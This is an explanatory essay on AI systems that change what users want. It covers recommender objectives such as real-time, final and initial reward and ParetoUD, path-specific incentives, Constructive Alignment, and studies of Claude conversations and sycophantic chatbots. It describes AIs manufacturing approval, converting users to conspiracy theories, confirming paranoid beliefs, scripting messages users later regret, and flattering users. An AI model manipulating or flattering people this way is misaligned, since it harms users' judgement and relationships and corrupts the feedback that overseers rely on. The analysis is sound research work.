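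Researchers have used several other baselines. Some of the field experiments reviewed in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) compared personalised recommendations with no recommendations, and others compared them with best-sellers or the most popular items. The choice of baseline could change whether a recommender looks harmful.

Even with a perfectly random feed, people's preferences may move for reasons unrelated to their good. The simulated users drifted towards 80° because the researchers had made choices more predictable there, and the penalty then treated preferences near 80° as safe.

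A further problem, which Carroll and colleagues recognise, is that earlier recommenders have already influenced users by the time a company predicts how they will change. The researchers therefore also use a user's later choices to estimate what she wanted at her first recorded interaction, then simulate her whole history again with random content. These estimates were generally somewhat less accurate than the forward predictions. They also reach back only as far as the logs, and a user may have arrived after years on another platform.

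Changes in the recommender can also look like changes in users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary campaign to promote social good left a platform more engaging after it ended. The evidence suggests the recommender had learned from users' behavior during the campaign. Someone looking only at clicks might conclude that users' tastes had changed. Carroll and colleagues' model can better distinguish the two because it also accounts for what the recommender showed users, but the correction depends on the accuracy of the model's assumption about how people choose.

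Even if an evaluator could overcome all this and learn exactly how someone's preferences would have developed without the recommender, those preferences needn't be better than the ones it produced. Finley might never have heard any jazz. A lonely man whose feed got him interested in running might otherwise have come to care about little except drinking. The penalty would still count against his feed, just as it would if the feed had led him from running to drinking.

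Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the penalty will also apply to some harmless ones. They suggest treating a large difference from the baseline as a reason to investigate, which is more modest than treating it as conclusive. Their later paper compares eight objectives, and natural shifts are only one of them.

### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid deciding which changes in preferences are good. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what we want it to be like and easy to harm by deliberate action, and they treat users' preferences as delicate.

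A video can earn a recommender clicks because the user already likes it, or because it changes her preferences so that she clicks more later. A *path-specific objective* rewards the system for the first effect and ignores the second:

score of an action = the reward it would bring if her preferences developed as they would after a default action

A recommender could benefit from turning a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. If the system holds his preferences fixed while it plans, every exposure to conspiracy content keeps its initial score of −100, so converting him never benefits the system, however far ahead it plans.

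Designers still have to choose the default. They can assume random recommendations, use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freeze the preferences as they are. But an inaccurate default does less damage here than in Carroll and colleagues' method. As long as the default doesn't depend on what the system does, the system gains nothing by changing the user, even if the default is inaccurate.

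But removing the incentive doesn't prevent the change. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. The path-specific robot takes the long way round for a reward of 1, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender with no incentive to convert Bob could still recommend conspiracy theories to him once a friend had converted him, or once it had converted him itself as a side effect.

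Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific training slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, and it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations moved preferences somewhat. The approach is therefore safe only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm them.

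Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and face influences from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason for doubt, because a few weeks of the algorithm shifted people's views on current events, possibly as a side effect of showing them what held their attention. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge this kind of risk, noting that the content a person finds most interesting might also radicalise them.

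Somebody also has to decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, the researchers protected users' interest in each topic but not their loyalty to the platform, because they thought it fine to build loyalty through good service. But if a user has come to check an app every hour, what she wants has changed too.

This is a process test because it depends on how the designers trained the system, not on anyone's preferences. The result still affects how much weight the user's approval deserves, because a system that isn't rewarded for making people like bad recommendations is less likely to have learned to do so, although it may do so by accident.

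### Changes that the user wanted

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that both methods ignore whether the user welcomes the change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because they feel they are missing out on good food. If a series of recipe videos brought this about, Carroll and colleagues' penalty would count the change against the recommender unless random videos would have had the same effect. A path-specific recommender would have no incentive to cause the change. Someone else with an identical viewing history might undergo the same change and resent it. Ashton and Franklin conclude that distinguishing welcome changes from unwelcome ones requires knowing users' meta-preferences.

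They are right that the logs can't show what users would otherwise have wanted. A guilty pleasure, which someone enjoys but wishes she didn't, produces the same clicks as a pleasure she is glad to have, so a company would have to ask her which it is. Ashton and Franklin suggest telling users how a recommendation is likely to change them and asking for their consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. A recommender could also show a user what it has inferred about her, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let her correct it.

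To ask for this kind of consent, the company must be able to predict how its recommendations will change people. It therefore still needs something like the first two steps of Carroll and colleagues' method, and meta-preferences would replace only the random baseline. Carroll and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that it may be useful to use people's preferences to judge the move from one set of preferences to another.

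### A user whose meta-preferences have moved

Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they concede that a recommender could target meta-preferences too, and say nobody knows how easy it would be to change them.

Suppose the woman with the video app joined hoping to become more patient with long interviews. Along with the quarrels, the feed shows her clips that mock interviewers as snobs. Six months later, she prefers quarrels and is glad to have lost her patience with anything longer. Asking for her consent before each clip might not have helped, because each clip slightly changed what she would accept next. Like Gandhi in the thought experiment about the pills, she could have agreed every time.

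| | Natural-shift penalty | Her meta-preferences now | Her meta-preferences when she joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always wanted to like mushrooms, and recipe videos helped | Counts against the feed | Approve | Approve |
| She came to like quarrels and wishes she hadn't | Counts against the feed | Object | Object |
| She came to like quarrels and to be glad of it | Counts against the feed | Approve | Object |

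Her present meta-preferences fail in the last row because the feed changed them together with her tastes. The economist David George saw this danger in 2001. As Carroll and colleagues report, he argued that most changes affect only people's first-order preferences, and that we can still judge welfare when second-order preferences change too, as long as they don't change in tandem with the first-order ones.

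Her meta-preferences from the day she joined give the intuitively right answer in all three rows, and the app can't have influenced them. But holding her to them risks lock-in at the level of meta-preferences. She might have joined hoping never to take an interest in politics, because her parents thought it vulgar, and later changed her mind after a friend was elected to the town council. If the app then helped her follow local politics, her original meta-preference would wrongly count against it.

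The evaluator could try to use Carroll and colleagues' method to estimate the meta-preferences a user would have had without the app. But clicks don't reveal meta-preferences, so the evaluator would have to ask people about them, and the app may have influenced those people. The estimate would also need a baseline, and random videos aren't a neutral one for meta-preferences, just as they aren't for tastes.

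Carroll and colleagues' counterfactual test relies mainly on the preferences users would have had if they had been shown random content. The new recommender can't affect those preferences, but the model that estimates them learns from the choices of people whom earlier recommenders influenced. A bad recommender could pass the test if the model underestimates how much the recommender changes users, or if random content would have led users to equally bad preferences. A test based on users' current meta-preferences (their preferences about what to prefer) would approve a bad recommender that had changed those too.

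## Eight objectives for an AI that can change what its user wants

Much of the trouble with the counterfactual test was that a company can't observe the preferences its users would have had without its recommender. Carroll and colleagues (2024) set this problem aside by assuming that designers already know how a user would rate everything an AI might do, in every state of mind the AI could put her in, and how each action would change her. Designers would still have to choose which of her ratings the AI should serve. They compare eight objectives and find that each one either rewards the AI for changing people in ways they may not want or restricts it so much that it can hardly do anything.

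### A model in which the user changes too

In the usual mathematical model of an AI agent, called a Markov decision process, the agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts and receives a reward set by a fixed rule. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed rule with one that depends on the user's *cognitive state*, which includes anything that affects how she rates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. An action then changes the situation and may also change the user, who will rate the next action differently.

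They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- s, the situation outside the user's mind, such as which videos she has watched;
- θ (theta), her cognitive state;
- a, the AI's action, which may be to do nothing;
- the probability of each possible next situation and cognitive state, given the present ones and the action;
- R(θ, t), the rating that the user would give, if she were in cognitive state θ, to what happens at step t.

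A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and π₀ is the policy of always doing nothing. The AI influences its user if her cognitive states are likely to develop differently under its policy than under π₀. This definition covers accidental effects as well as intended ones.

The model lets any version of the user rate any step, even a version who didn't exist at the time. A sober man can say what he would like his friends to do when he is drunk, and when he is drunk he can give a different answer to the same question. Adding up one version's ratings over n steps, and averaging over chance events, gives that version's verdict on a whole policy:

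EU(θ, π) = expected value of R(θ, 0) + R(θ, 1) + … + R(θ, n − 1)

Sometimes a single policy gets the highest total from every version of the user that the AI could bring about. If no policy does, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*.

A programmer who treats the user's cognitive state as part of the situation and writes one rule to cover every combination still faces the ambiguity, because she has to decide what the rule should be. If it uses whatever rating the user gives at the time, she has picked one of the eight objectives. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have picked an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process, but this doesn't determine which objective they should pick.

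### Bob's conversion under three objectives

Bob has only two cognitive states: he either holds his original views or is a conspiracy theorist. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy theories, which converts him or keeps him converted, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. His ratings are the same as Diana's, the tired woman whom an AI trainer can nudge to exercise.

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
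|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's rating | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob's rating | +100 | −100 |

Original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while converted Bob always wants to see them, even if he stops believing them. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Three of the eight objectives differ only in which Bob does the rating:

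- *Real-time reward* adds up R(θₜ, t), so Bob rates each step as he is when it begins.
- *Final reward* adds up R(θₙ, t), so the Bob who exists at the end rates every step.
- *Initial reward* adds up R(θ₀, t), so the Bob who existed at the start rates every step.

If the AI does nothing, Bob stays as he was and all three objectives give the same total. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the totals are very different.

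| | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, by any of the three objectives | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Show conspiracy theories, by real-time reward | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Show conspiracy theories, by final reward | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Show conspiracy theories, by initial reward | −100 | −200 | −300 |

Real-time reward is meant to let the person living through a moment be the one who judges it. An AI maximising it would leave Bob alone if it planned one or two steps ahead, but would convert him if it planned three, because the conversion loses 100 points once and then earns 100 points at every later step. If original Bob hated the idea ten times as much and rated it at −1,000, the AI would still convert him once it planned 13 steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two cognitive states, no chance events and an irreversible change.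 In these cases, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the user's average rating would be higher afterwards than it could be without the change.

Even if original Bob really minded conspiracy theories, rating them low enough to outweigh everything converted Bob could gain would not solve the problem. Converted Bob could raise his own ratings in reply, and this contest would never end.

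Real-time reward can even favour something that every version of the user opposes. Suppose a woman ordinarily rates the AI doing nothing at 5 and influencing her at 0. Once influenced, she rates them at 25 and 20. Both versions of her would prefer the AI to do nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. If both versions use the same scale, real-time reward can be defended on the grounds that she is better off at 20 than she was at 5. But the influence may only have made her a more generous rater, which would produce the same numbers.

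Final reward favours converting Bob even if the AI plans only one step ahead. The case for it is that people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight, but here the AI's actions determine what Bob values when he looks back. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on ratings of finished answers.

### The reluctant poet and the converted Bob

Under the initial reward objective, the AI leaves Bob alone, which is what most people would want. The AI also seems to have no reason to change its user's views, because it ignores any such change. But the objective has two faults, one of which appears if Bob's story starts a little later.

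Suppose a friend has already converted Bob when the AI first learns his preferences. Initial reward now gives every conspiracy theory +100 points and doing nothing −100. The result is lock-in, because if Bob later talks to his sister and returns to his original views, the best policy under this objective is to convert him again, although by then he would rate that at −100. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because an AI that kept him converted would find the same preferences each time. A therapy chatbot could do similar harm if it learned a patient's preferences while he believed that his unhealthy habits of thought were sensible. It might keep encouraging those habits when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

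The other fault is that serving someone's initial preferences can change him. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and rate each further step of it at −10.

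An AI that judges outcomes by Derek's initial preferences should get him writing and keep him at it indefinitely. This would turn him from a man who longs to be a poet into one who wishes he weren't. The objective rewards the AI for giving him a certain life, not for changing his preferences, but living that life changes them.

It's debatable whether the AI would wrong Derek. People often give up happiness for an achievement, and he wanted this one even if it made him unhappy. But the example refutes the claim that an AI that serves initial preferences has no incentive to change people. It also shows that the objective sets no limit on how miserable someone may become in pursuit of an ambition he no longer has.

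Under final reward, the best policy is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then let him stop. His old ambition returns, and he looks back with approval on a period he disliked while it lasted.

### Five more objectives

The remaining objectives try to prevent influence, ignore the future, pick a single authority or require agreement.

| Objective | What the AI does | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
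| Natural shifts reward | Maximises the sum, over every t and θ, of P(θₜ = θ under π₀) × R(θ, t) | Preferences can develop as they would without the AI | Can still change the user, and rules out improving on her natural development |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maximises the sum of R(θₜ, t), using only policies under which θ develops exactly as it would under π₀ | Pleases the user without influencing her | Often leaves nothing to do |
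| Myopic reward | Maximises R(θₜ, t) for the present step alone | Changing the user's later ratings earns nothing | Some influence pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | Maximises the sum of R(θ*, t) for one chosen state θ* | Uses the right standard, if designers know it | Somebody has to choose θ*, and serving it can still change the user |
| ParetoUD | Picks an efficient policy from those with EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, π₀) for every θ | Leaves no version of the user worse off by her own ratings | Often permits only inaction |

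Natural shifts reward, which designers would have to estimate from data, works better for Bob than initial reward does if he starts out converted. Without the AI, he would return to his original views after one step, and the objective uses those views from then on. But it fails Derek because, if nobody encouraged him, he would go on wanting to be a poet. His natural preferences are the same as his initial ones, so the AI pushes him into poetry, as it does under initial reward.

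Constrained real-time reward avoids this by ruling out every policy that would change how the user develops. It therefore rules out most of what a tutor or therapist is meant to do. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, it permits the AI only to do nothing.

An AI with a myopic reward has no incentive to convert original Bob, because converting him loses 100 points immediately and the later gains don't count. But if somebody else converts him, the AI will keep him supplied with conspiracy theories. It will also favour clickbait, which earns a click now but makes the user distrust later recommendations. A system that plans further ahead would take that lost trust into account, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning. However, longer planning can also give the system an incentive to convert Bob.

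It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A recommender might choose one video at a time but pick the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. That prediction already includes the video's effect on what the viewer does next. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system ends up with the same policy as one that plans ahead if the company keeps retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough.

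Privileged reward gives good results if the designers choose the right standpoint. For example, if they choose original Bob and energised Diana, the AI leaves Bob alone and gets Diana to exercise. But because Bob's and Diana's ratings are identical, the designers have to rely on their own view that exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories aren't. That is easy for two cases, but a social media feed affects users' hobbies, holidays and politics at once, and nobody can choose the right standpoint for each of these by hand.

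The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving priority to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody has been in that condition, so designers would have to guess what such a person would want.

### Why agreement escapes the circle

ParetoUD is a formal version of the agreement test. Its main condition, which Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguous desirability*, is that every version of the user must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Over three steps, converted Bob gives the conspiracy theories 300 points and doing nothing −300. Original Bob gives the conspiracy theories −300 and doing nothing 30, which is enough to rule the policy out.

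This avoids the circularity because the AI gains nothing by producing approval. Converting Bob creates a supporter, but original Bob's −300 still counts after he has gone, and converted Bob's enthusiasm can't outweigh it. Altered preferences can block a policy but can never justify one by themselves. The test also compares ratings only within each version of a person, so nobody has to decide whether 100 points mean as much to converted Bob as to original Bob.

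Some influence is still allowed. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but the future cook, the future teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so an AI may encourage either career.

Doing nothing would also pass, since it is never worse than itself, so the objective needs a second condition. *Pareto efficiency* excludes a passing policy if another passing policy is better for at least one version of the user and no worse for the others. This rules out leaving Taylor stuck but allows either career, so the AI could choose between them arbitrarily.

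### Why it usually permits only inaction

Giving every version a veto lets small objections block large benefits. Tired Diana doesn't want a nudge, so the AI trainer must leave her on the couch, however grateful she would be later. A bored pupil who would slightly prefer to be left alone can block a tutor who would have given him a lifelong love of mathematics. Under ParetoUD, inaction is the best policy in four of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list every objective's best policy. They admit that this is its main weakness, and suggest that if only inaction passes, designers may need to consider whether to build the system at all.

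Doing nothing is good advice when nobody needs the product, but it isn't always harmless. Elsa, whom a cult conditioned to love jazz, might refuse help leaving the cult. A test based on her present standpoint would then forbid an AI from offering that help, even though the cult produced that standpoint. The test therefore preserves the effects of other people's manipulation while preventing the AI from manipulating her.

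It also isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing, since a recommender has to show its users something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. A company that chose an unbearable default feed could make almost any alternative pass the test.

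The fifth example shows a different problem, because a doubtful policy passes. Charlie would like to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and therefore drinks two. He rates his situation at −1 before this and at −5 afterwards, because he still misses his target and is now anxious as well.

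ParetoUD allows the AI to frighten Charlie. He originally wanted to drink two units and now does, and his anxious versions also prefer two to one. The anxiety doesn't count against the policy, because original Charlie doesn't feel it and anxious Charlie feels it however much he drinks. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. Pettigrew's second would-be parent presents a similar problem, because he favours adoption at both times but ends up with a life he hardly values. To count this kind of harm, an evaluator must compare how the two versions feel, which is the comparison the agreement test was designed to avoid. Under real-time reward, which makes that comparison, the AI leaves Charlie alone.

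### Deciding which standpoints get a veto

The formal test gives a veto to every *reachable* cognitive state, meaning any state that has some chance of arising under at least one policy the AI could follow. Oddly, this means that an AI with more ways of changing people is allowed to do less. Suppose a tutoring program plans to teach a girl chemistry but could, under a very different policy, make her hate science. The version of her that hates science would rather skip the lessons, so she vetoes them, even though the program will never make the girl hate science. A cruder program that couldn't make anyone hate science would be allowed to teach her.

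Designers could instead give a veto only to the user as she is before the policy and as she would be after it. This is close to a condition that Pettigrew proposed for government nudges, and Carroll and colleagues describe their own as a generalisation of it. It would let the chemistry lessons go ahead, provided the girl wanted them at the start. But it would also let an AI avoid objections by keeping the user from becoming someone who would object. For example, an assistant might keep a contented user from meeting anyone who would make her doubt it, so that she approves both now and later. To rule this out, designers would also have to give a veto to the user as she would be without the AI.

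Adding wiser standpoints doesn't make the test more permissive, because each standpoint has a veto. A fully informed version of Diana might strongly favour the nudge, but tired Diana could still veto it. To let the nudge through, designers would have to exclude tired Diana. They would then be deciding which influences are legitimate, which the agreement test was supposed to let them avoid.

The AI also needs ratings from versions of the user who don't exist yet. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning these from other people who are already in those cognitive states, so existing conspiracy theorists would supply the ratings of converted Bob. This method assumes that two people in the same state rate things alike. It also gives power to whoever recruits the sample, because a company could leave out former users who came to hate its product, and they are the most likely to object.

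### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a test is of little use if it nearly always leads to inaction, since AI systems will inevitably influence their users. They would rather limit that influence than forbid it. They propose that the AI maximise the user's well-being over a whole *trajectory*, the sequence of situations, actions, beliefs and preferences she goes through. Well-being here includes both objective flourishing and getting what she wants. The AI can't observe it directly, so it has to estimate it from what she does and says.

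The AI may only use policies that respect certain constraints. One of them, *reflective endorsement*, is a version of the later-approval test. It sets a limit, ε, on how dissatisfied the user may be with the trajectory when she judges it by her preferences at the last step, T:

dissatisfaction with the trajectory, judged from θ at step T ≤ ε

By itself, this constraint would be circular, because converted Bob has no complaints. But satisfying it doesn't justify a policy, which must also meet other conditions:

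- *Inner coherence* limits the conflict between the user's momentary wants, practical goals, commitments and values.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far her expected preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids policies that are expected to increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- *Empowerment* tells the AI to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants, though Kanwal and Tran don't give a formula for this one.

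Three earlier cases, including the woman whose video app made her like clips of strangers arguing, suggest how much each constraint would help.

| Would the constraint stop it? | Bob's conversion | The woman's taste for quarrels | Derek's life as a poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective endorsement | No | No, if she is glad of it | Yes, if he ends up regretting it |
| Inner coherence | No, if his whole outlook changes | No, if she is glad of it | Perhaps |
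| Epistemic integrity | Yes, if the theories are false | No | No, unless the AI misleads him |
| Bounded influence | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit |

Reflective endorsement is useful for Derek, the unhappy poet, because it lets him object, which he can't do under initial reward. It does nothing about a change that leaves people pleased. Inner coherence can even make matters worse. If the woman likes quarrels but wishes she didn't, the conflict counts against the feed. The feed could reduce the conflict by leading her back to long interviews or by wearing down her wish to be patient. Either would satisfy the constraint, so it would penalise a partial manipulation but accept a complete one.

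Epistemic integrity is different because it doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but it is designed to cover only factual error. The quarrels on the woman's screen happened, and she may have no false beliefs about them.

In her case, everything therefore depends on bounded influence. Kanwal and Tran measure it by comparing expected preferences under the AI's policy, π, with expected preferences under the baseline, π₀:

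influence at step t = distance between the average θₜ under π and the average θₜ under π₀

The distance between the user's preferences and the baseline must stay below a fixed cap at every step, and its sum over all the steps must stay within a budget. The paper describes the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far her preferences have moved from the baseline, however slowly they moved. This is an advantage, because an AI couldn't get round the cap with a series of small steps, like Gandhi's pills, unless its designers reset the baseline to her new preferences every month.

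However, the formula compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose political views run from −100 to +100, and a feed has an even chance of moving a moderate user from 0 to −40 or to +40. Her expected position is still 0, so the formula gives an influence of zero. Constrained real-time reward would forbid this feed because it compares the probabilities of all the paths a user might take. Kanwal and Tran could repair their constraint by also comparing the probabilities of all outcomes.

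Setting the limits is harder. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the tolerances open, and present the framework as a starting point. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for educational software. A video company could argue on the same grounds for comparing its feed with a rival's, but then a harmful feed would be acceptable if the rival's were equally harmful. A limit that allows a child to learn to love reading may also allow an adult to lose interest in it. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for people whose existing preferences involve addiction or violence, and they want designers to state such judgements openly. That would make the judgements easier to criticise, but nobody can say which policies the framework permits until somebody chooses the numbers.

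Even within the limits designers set, two parts of the framework depend on altered preferences. The AI estimates well-being partly from the user's own behaviour and feedback, so it can raise its estimate by making her easier to please. Empowerment applies when the AI is unsure what she wants, so it applies less once a feed has made her tastes simple and predictable. The framework also has no constraint based on her initial preferences. If she asked on her first day never to become someone who enjoys watching strangers quarrel, the AI could ignore her request as long as the change was small enough and she didn't mind it afterwards. Giving her a veto would close this gap but bring back much of the caution that Kanwal and Tran wanted to escape.

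The agreement test uses the user's original preferences, which the AI hasn't touched, and all the altered ones it could produce. A bad policy can't pass merely by making her like the result, but it can pass if the default is bad enough, if designers leave out a standpoint that would rule it out, or if, like Charlie, she becomes someone who feels worse whatever happens. *Constructive Alignment* uses her final preferences, which the AI has helped shape, and relies on limits on error and influence to catch approval the AI has manufactured. A bad system could satisfy those limits by changing her slightly less than they allow and never telling her anything false.

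## Chatbot ratings before and after users act on the advice

Carroll and colleagues assumed that designers could get a rating from every version of a user. Chatbot companies get much less, often only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the users who bother to click. Suppose a man who has argued with his girlfriend asks a chatbot what to text her. He gives the draft a thumbs-up and sends it. If she then blocks his number, he may wish he had written his own message, but the company already has his rating.

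The later-approval test might work better if the company asked him again after he had acted. A study of Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, gives some evidence on whether it would.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They illustrate each kind of distortion with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot causes *reality distortion* if it convinces her that the land is only scrub, *value judgement distortion* if it pressures her into putting economic needs above a forest she cares about, and *action distortion* if it drafts a public comment that doesn't express her view and she submits it.

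A single conversation rarely shows what someone valued beforehand, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations such as those about coding help. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened. The rates of severe potential below come from Anthropic's summary of the paper.

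| Kind of distortion | Typical conversation | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a user's belief that colleagues or the government are spying on him | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and tells her to leave | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | Claude writes romantic messages, which the user sends word for word | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

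Mild potential was far more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. It was also more common among users who were distressed, dependent on Claude or emotionally attached to it.

These rates are rough. When the researchers compared Opus's ratings with people's on a four-level scale, over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a lenient standard, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases.

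Claude seldom pushed its opinions on people who hadn't asked for them. Users typically asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answer with little resistance. Many of these conversations would probably pass Christman's test of autonomy, since the users welcomed the process at the time.

### Ratings from a separate sample

The ratings came from a different set of conversations. When a Claude user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic receives the conversation and keeps it longer than other conversations. Sharma and colleagues classified 563,612 of these rated conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, in the same way as the December sample. Users had given 79.8% of them a thumbs-up.

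| Rated conversations | Share of thumbs-up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion | Higher |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user had adopted a value judgement from Claude and disowned it | Much lower |
| The user had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it | Much lower |

People liked conversations that might mislead them, but stopped liking them once they had acted on a moral judgement taken from Claude or sent a message it had scripted. Some told Claude, "You made me do stupid things." This seems to support waiting until users have acted before asking whether they approve. However, users who had acted on false beliefs seemed to go on liking the conversations.

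However, the table compares ratings of different conversations, because nobody in the study rated the same advice twice. People also chose whether to rate, so someone whose message went badly might have complained to Claude and clicked thumbs-down, complained to a friend instead, or never opened the app again. The sample is large, but the last two rows probably cover a tiny part of it. The December sample was almost three times as big and contained no value judgement distortion that had actually happened.

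### Regret as part of the definition

A more serious problem is that the researchers used regret to decide which conversations belonged in the last two rows. Opus could record action distortion only if the user had acted because of Claude and also expressed regret, resentment or a recognition that the action didn't reflect their own judgement. For value judgements, the user had to have adopted a moral view from Claude and later disowned it. These users had just told Claude they regretted its advice, so it isn't surprising that they gave it fewer thumbs-up.

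For false beliefs, Opus could instead go by the user's expressed conviction, such as "You've opened my eyes", as long as the belief was false or unfounded. These users had often just thanked Claude, so their high ratings aren't surprising either.

Some of the contrast between the rows therefore comes from how the researchers defined them. Suppose 100 men send messages that one chatbot wrote and 100 send messages that another wrote. Five regret using the first chatbot and 60 regret using the second. If an evaluator looks only at the ratings from men who expressed regret, both chatbots will get very low scores, and she won't learn that 12 times as many men regretted using the second. She would need to question all 200 men to find that out.

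Anthropic's summary makes the result sound simpler than it is. It opens with the claim that users tend to rate these conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them, and mentions the exception for false beliefs only later. It also describes the users with false beliefs as appearing to have acted on those beliefs, although the researchers also counted users who had only said they were convinced.

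Opus's instructions on value judgement distortion treat a change of values as genuine moral learning if the user has reflected on it and feels that the new view is authentically his. Suppose Claude persuades a man that loyalty to old friends is childish, and after thinking it over he is glad to be rid of that loyalty. The researchers' method would probably record no distortion, whether Claude had given him wise advice or worn him down.

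Sharma and colleagues found no such cases in 1.5 million conversations, but this is not reassuring, because their method can detect a change of values only if the change is incomplete enough for the user to object. *Constructive Alignment*'s limit on inner conflict has the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn that people can lose themselves gradually, without noticing, as they sometimes do in a relationship.

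### When waiting helps

Despite these problems, the man who texted his girlfriend can probably judge the advice better after she replies, because her reply gives him evidence that didn't come from the chatbot. If she says the message didn't sound like him, he can reread it and see that she is right. His later opinion is still imperfect evidence about the advice, because she might have left him whatever he wrote.

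Events can also contradict a false belief, but the believer may explain them away. In the severe cases, users took coincidences and technical faults as proof of a conspiracy, and each confirmation from Claude as further proof. Some lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble. Most users in whom Opus found reality distortion still expressed belief rather than regret. The definition doesn't fully explain this result, because Opus could also have counted people who felt foolish for believing Claude. However, people who had stopped believing may have had less reason to keep talking to Claude about it.

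Waiting therefore helps only if the user learns something in the meantime that the chatbot hasn't already taught him to dismiss. If he asks the chatbot each evening what the day's events mean, waiting may even make his judgment of the advice worse.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how users would have rated a less agreeable answer, because each user saw only the answer Claude gave. Experiments can provide that comparison by randomly assigning people to different chatbots.

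Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with their users. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases, on average, the models said the poster was not at fault.

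They then ran two experiments to see how such support affects people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read an AI response that took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the participant had done.

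| Flattering AI compared with critical AI | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

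"Repair" means apologising, doing something to make things better or changing one's behaviour. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason people felt less need to apologise. Participants were about equally likely to describe the flattering and critical chatbots as objective or fair.

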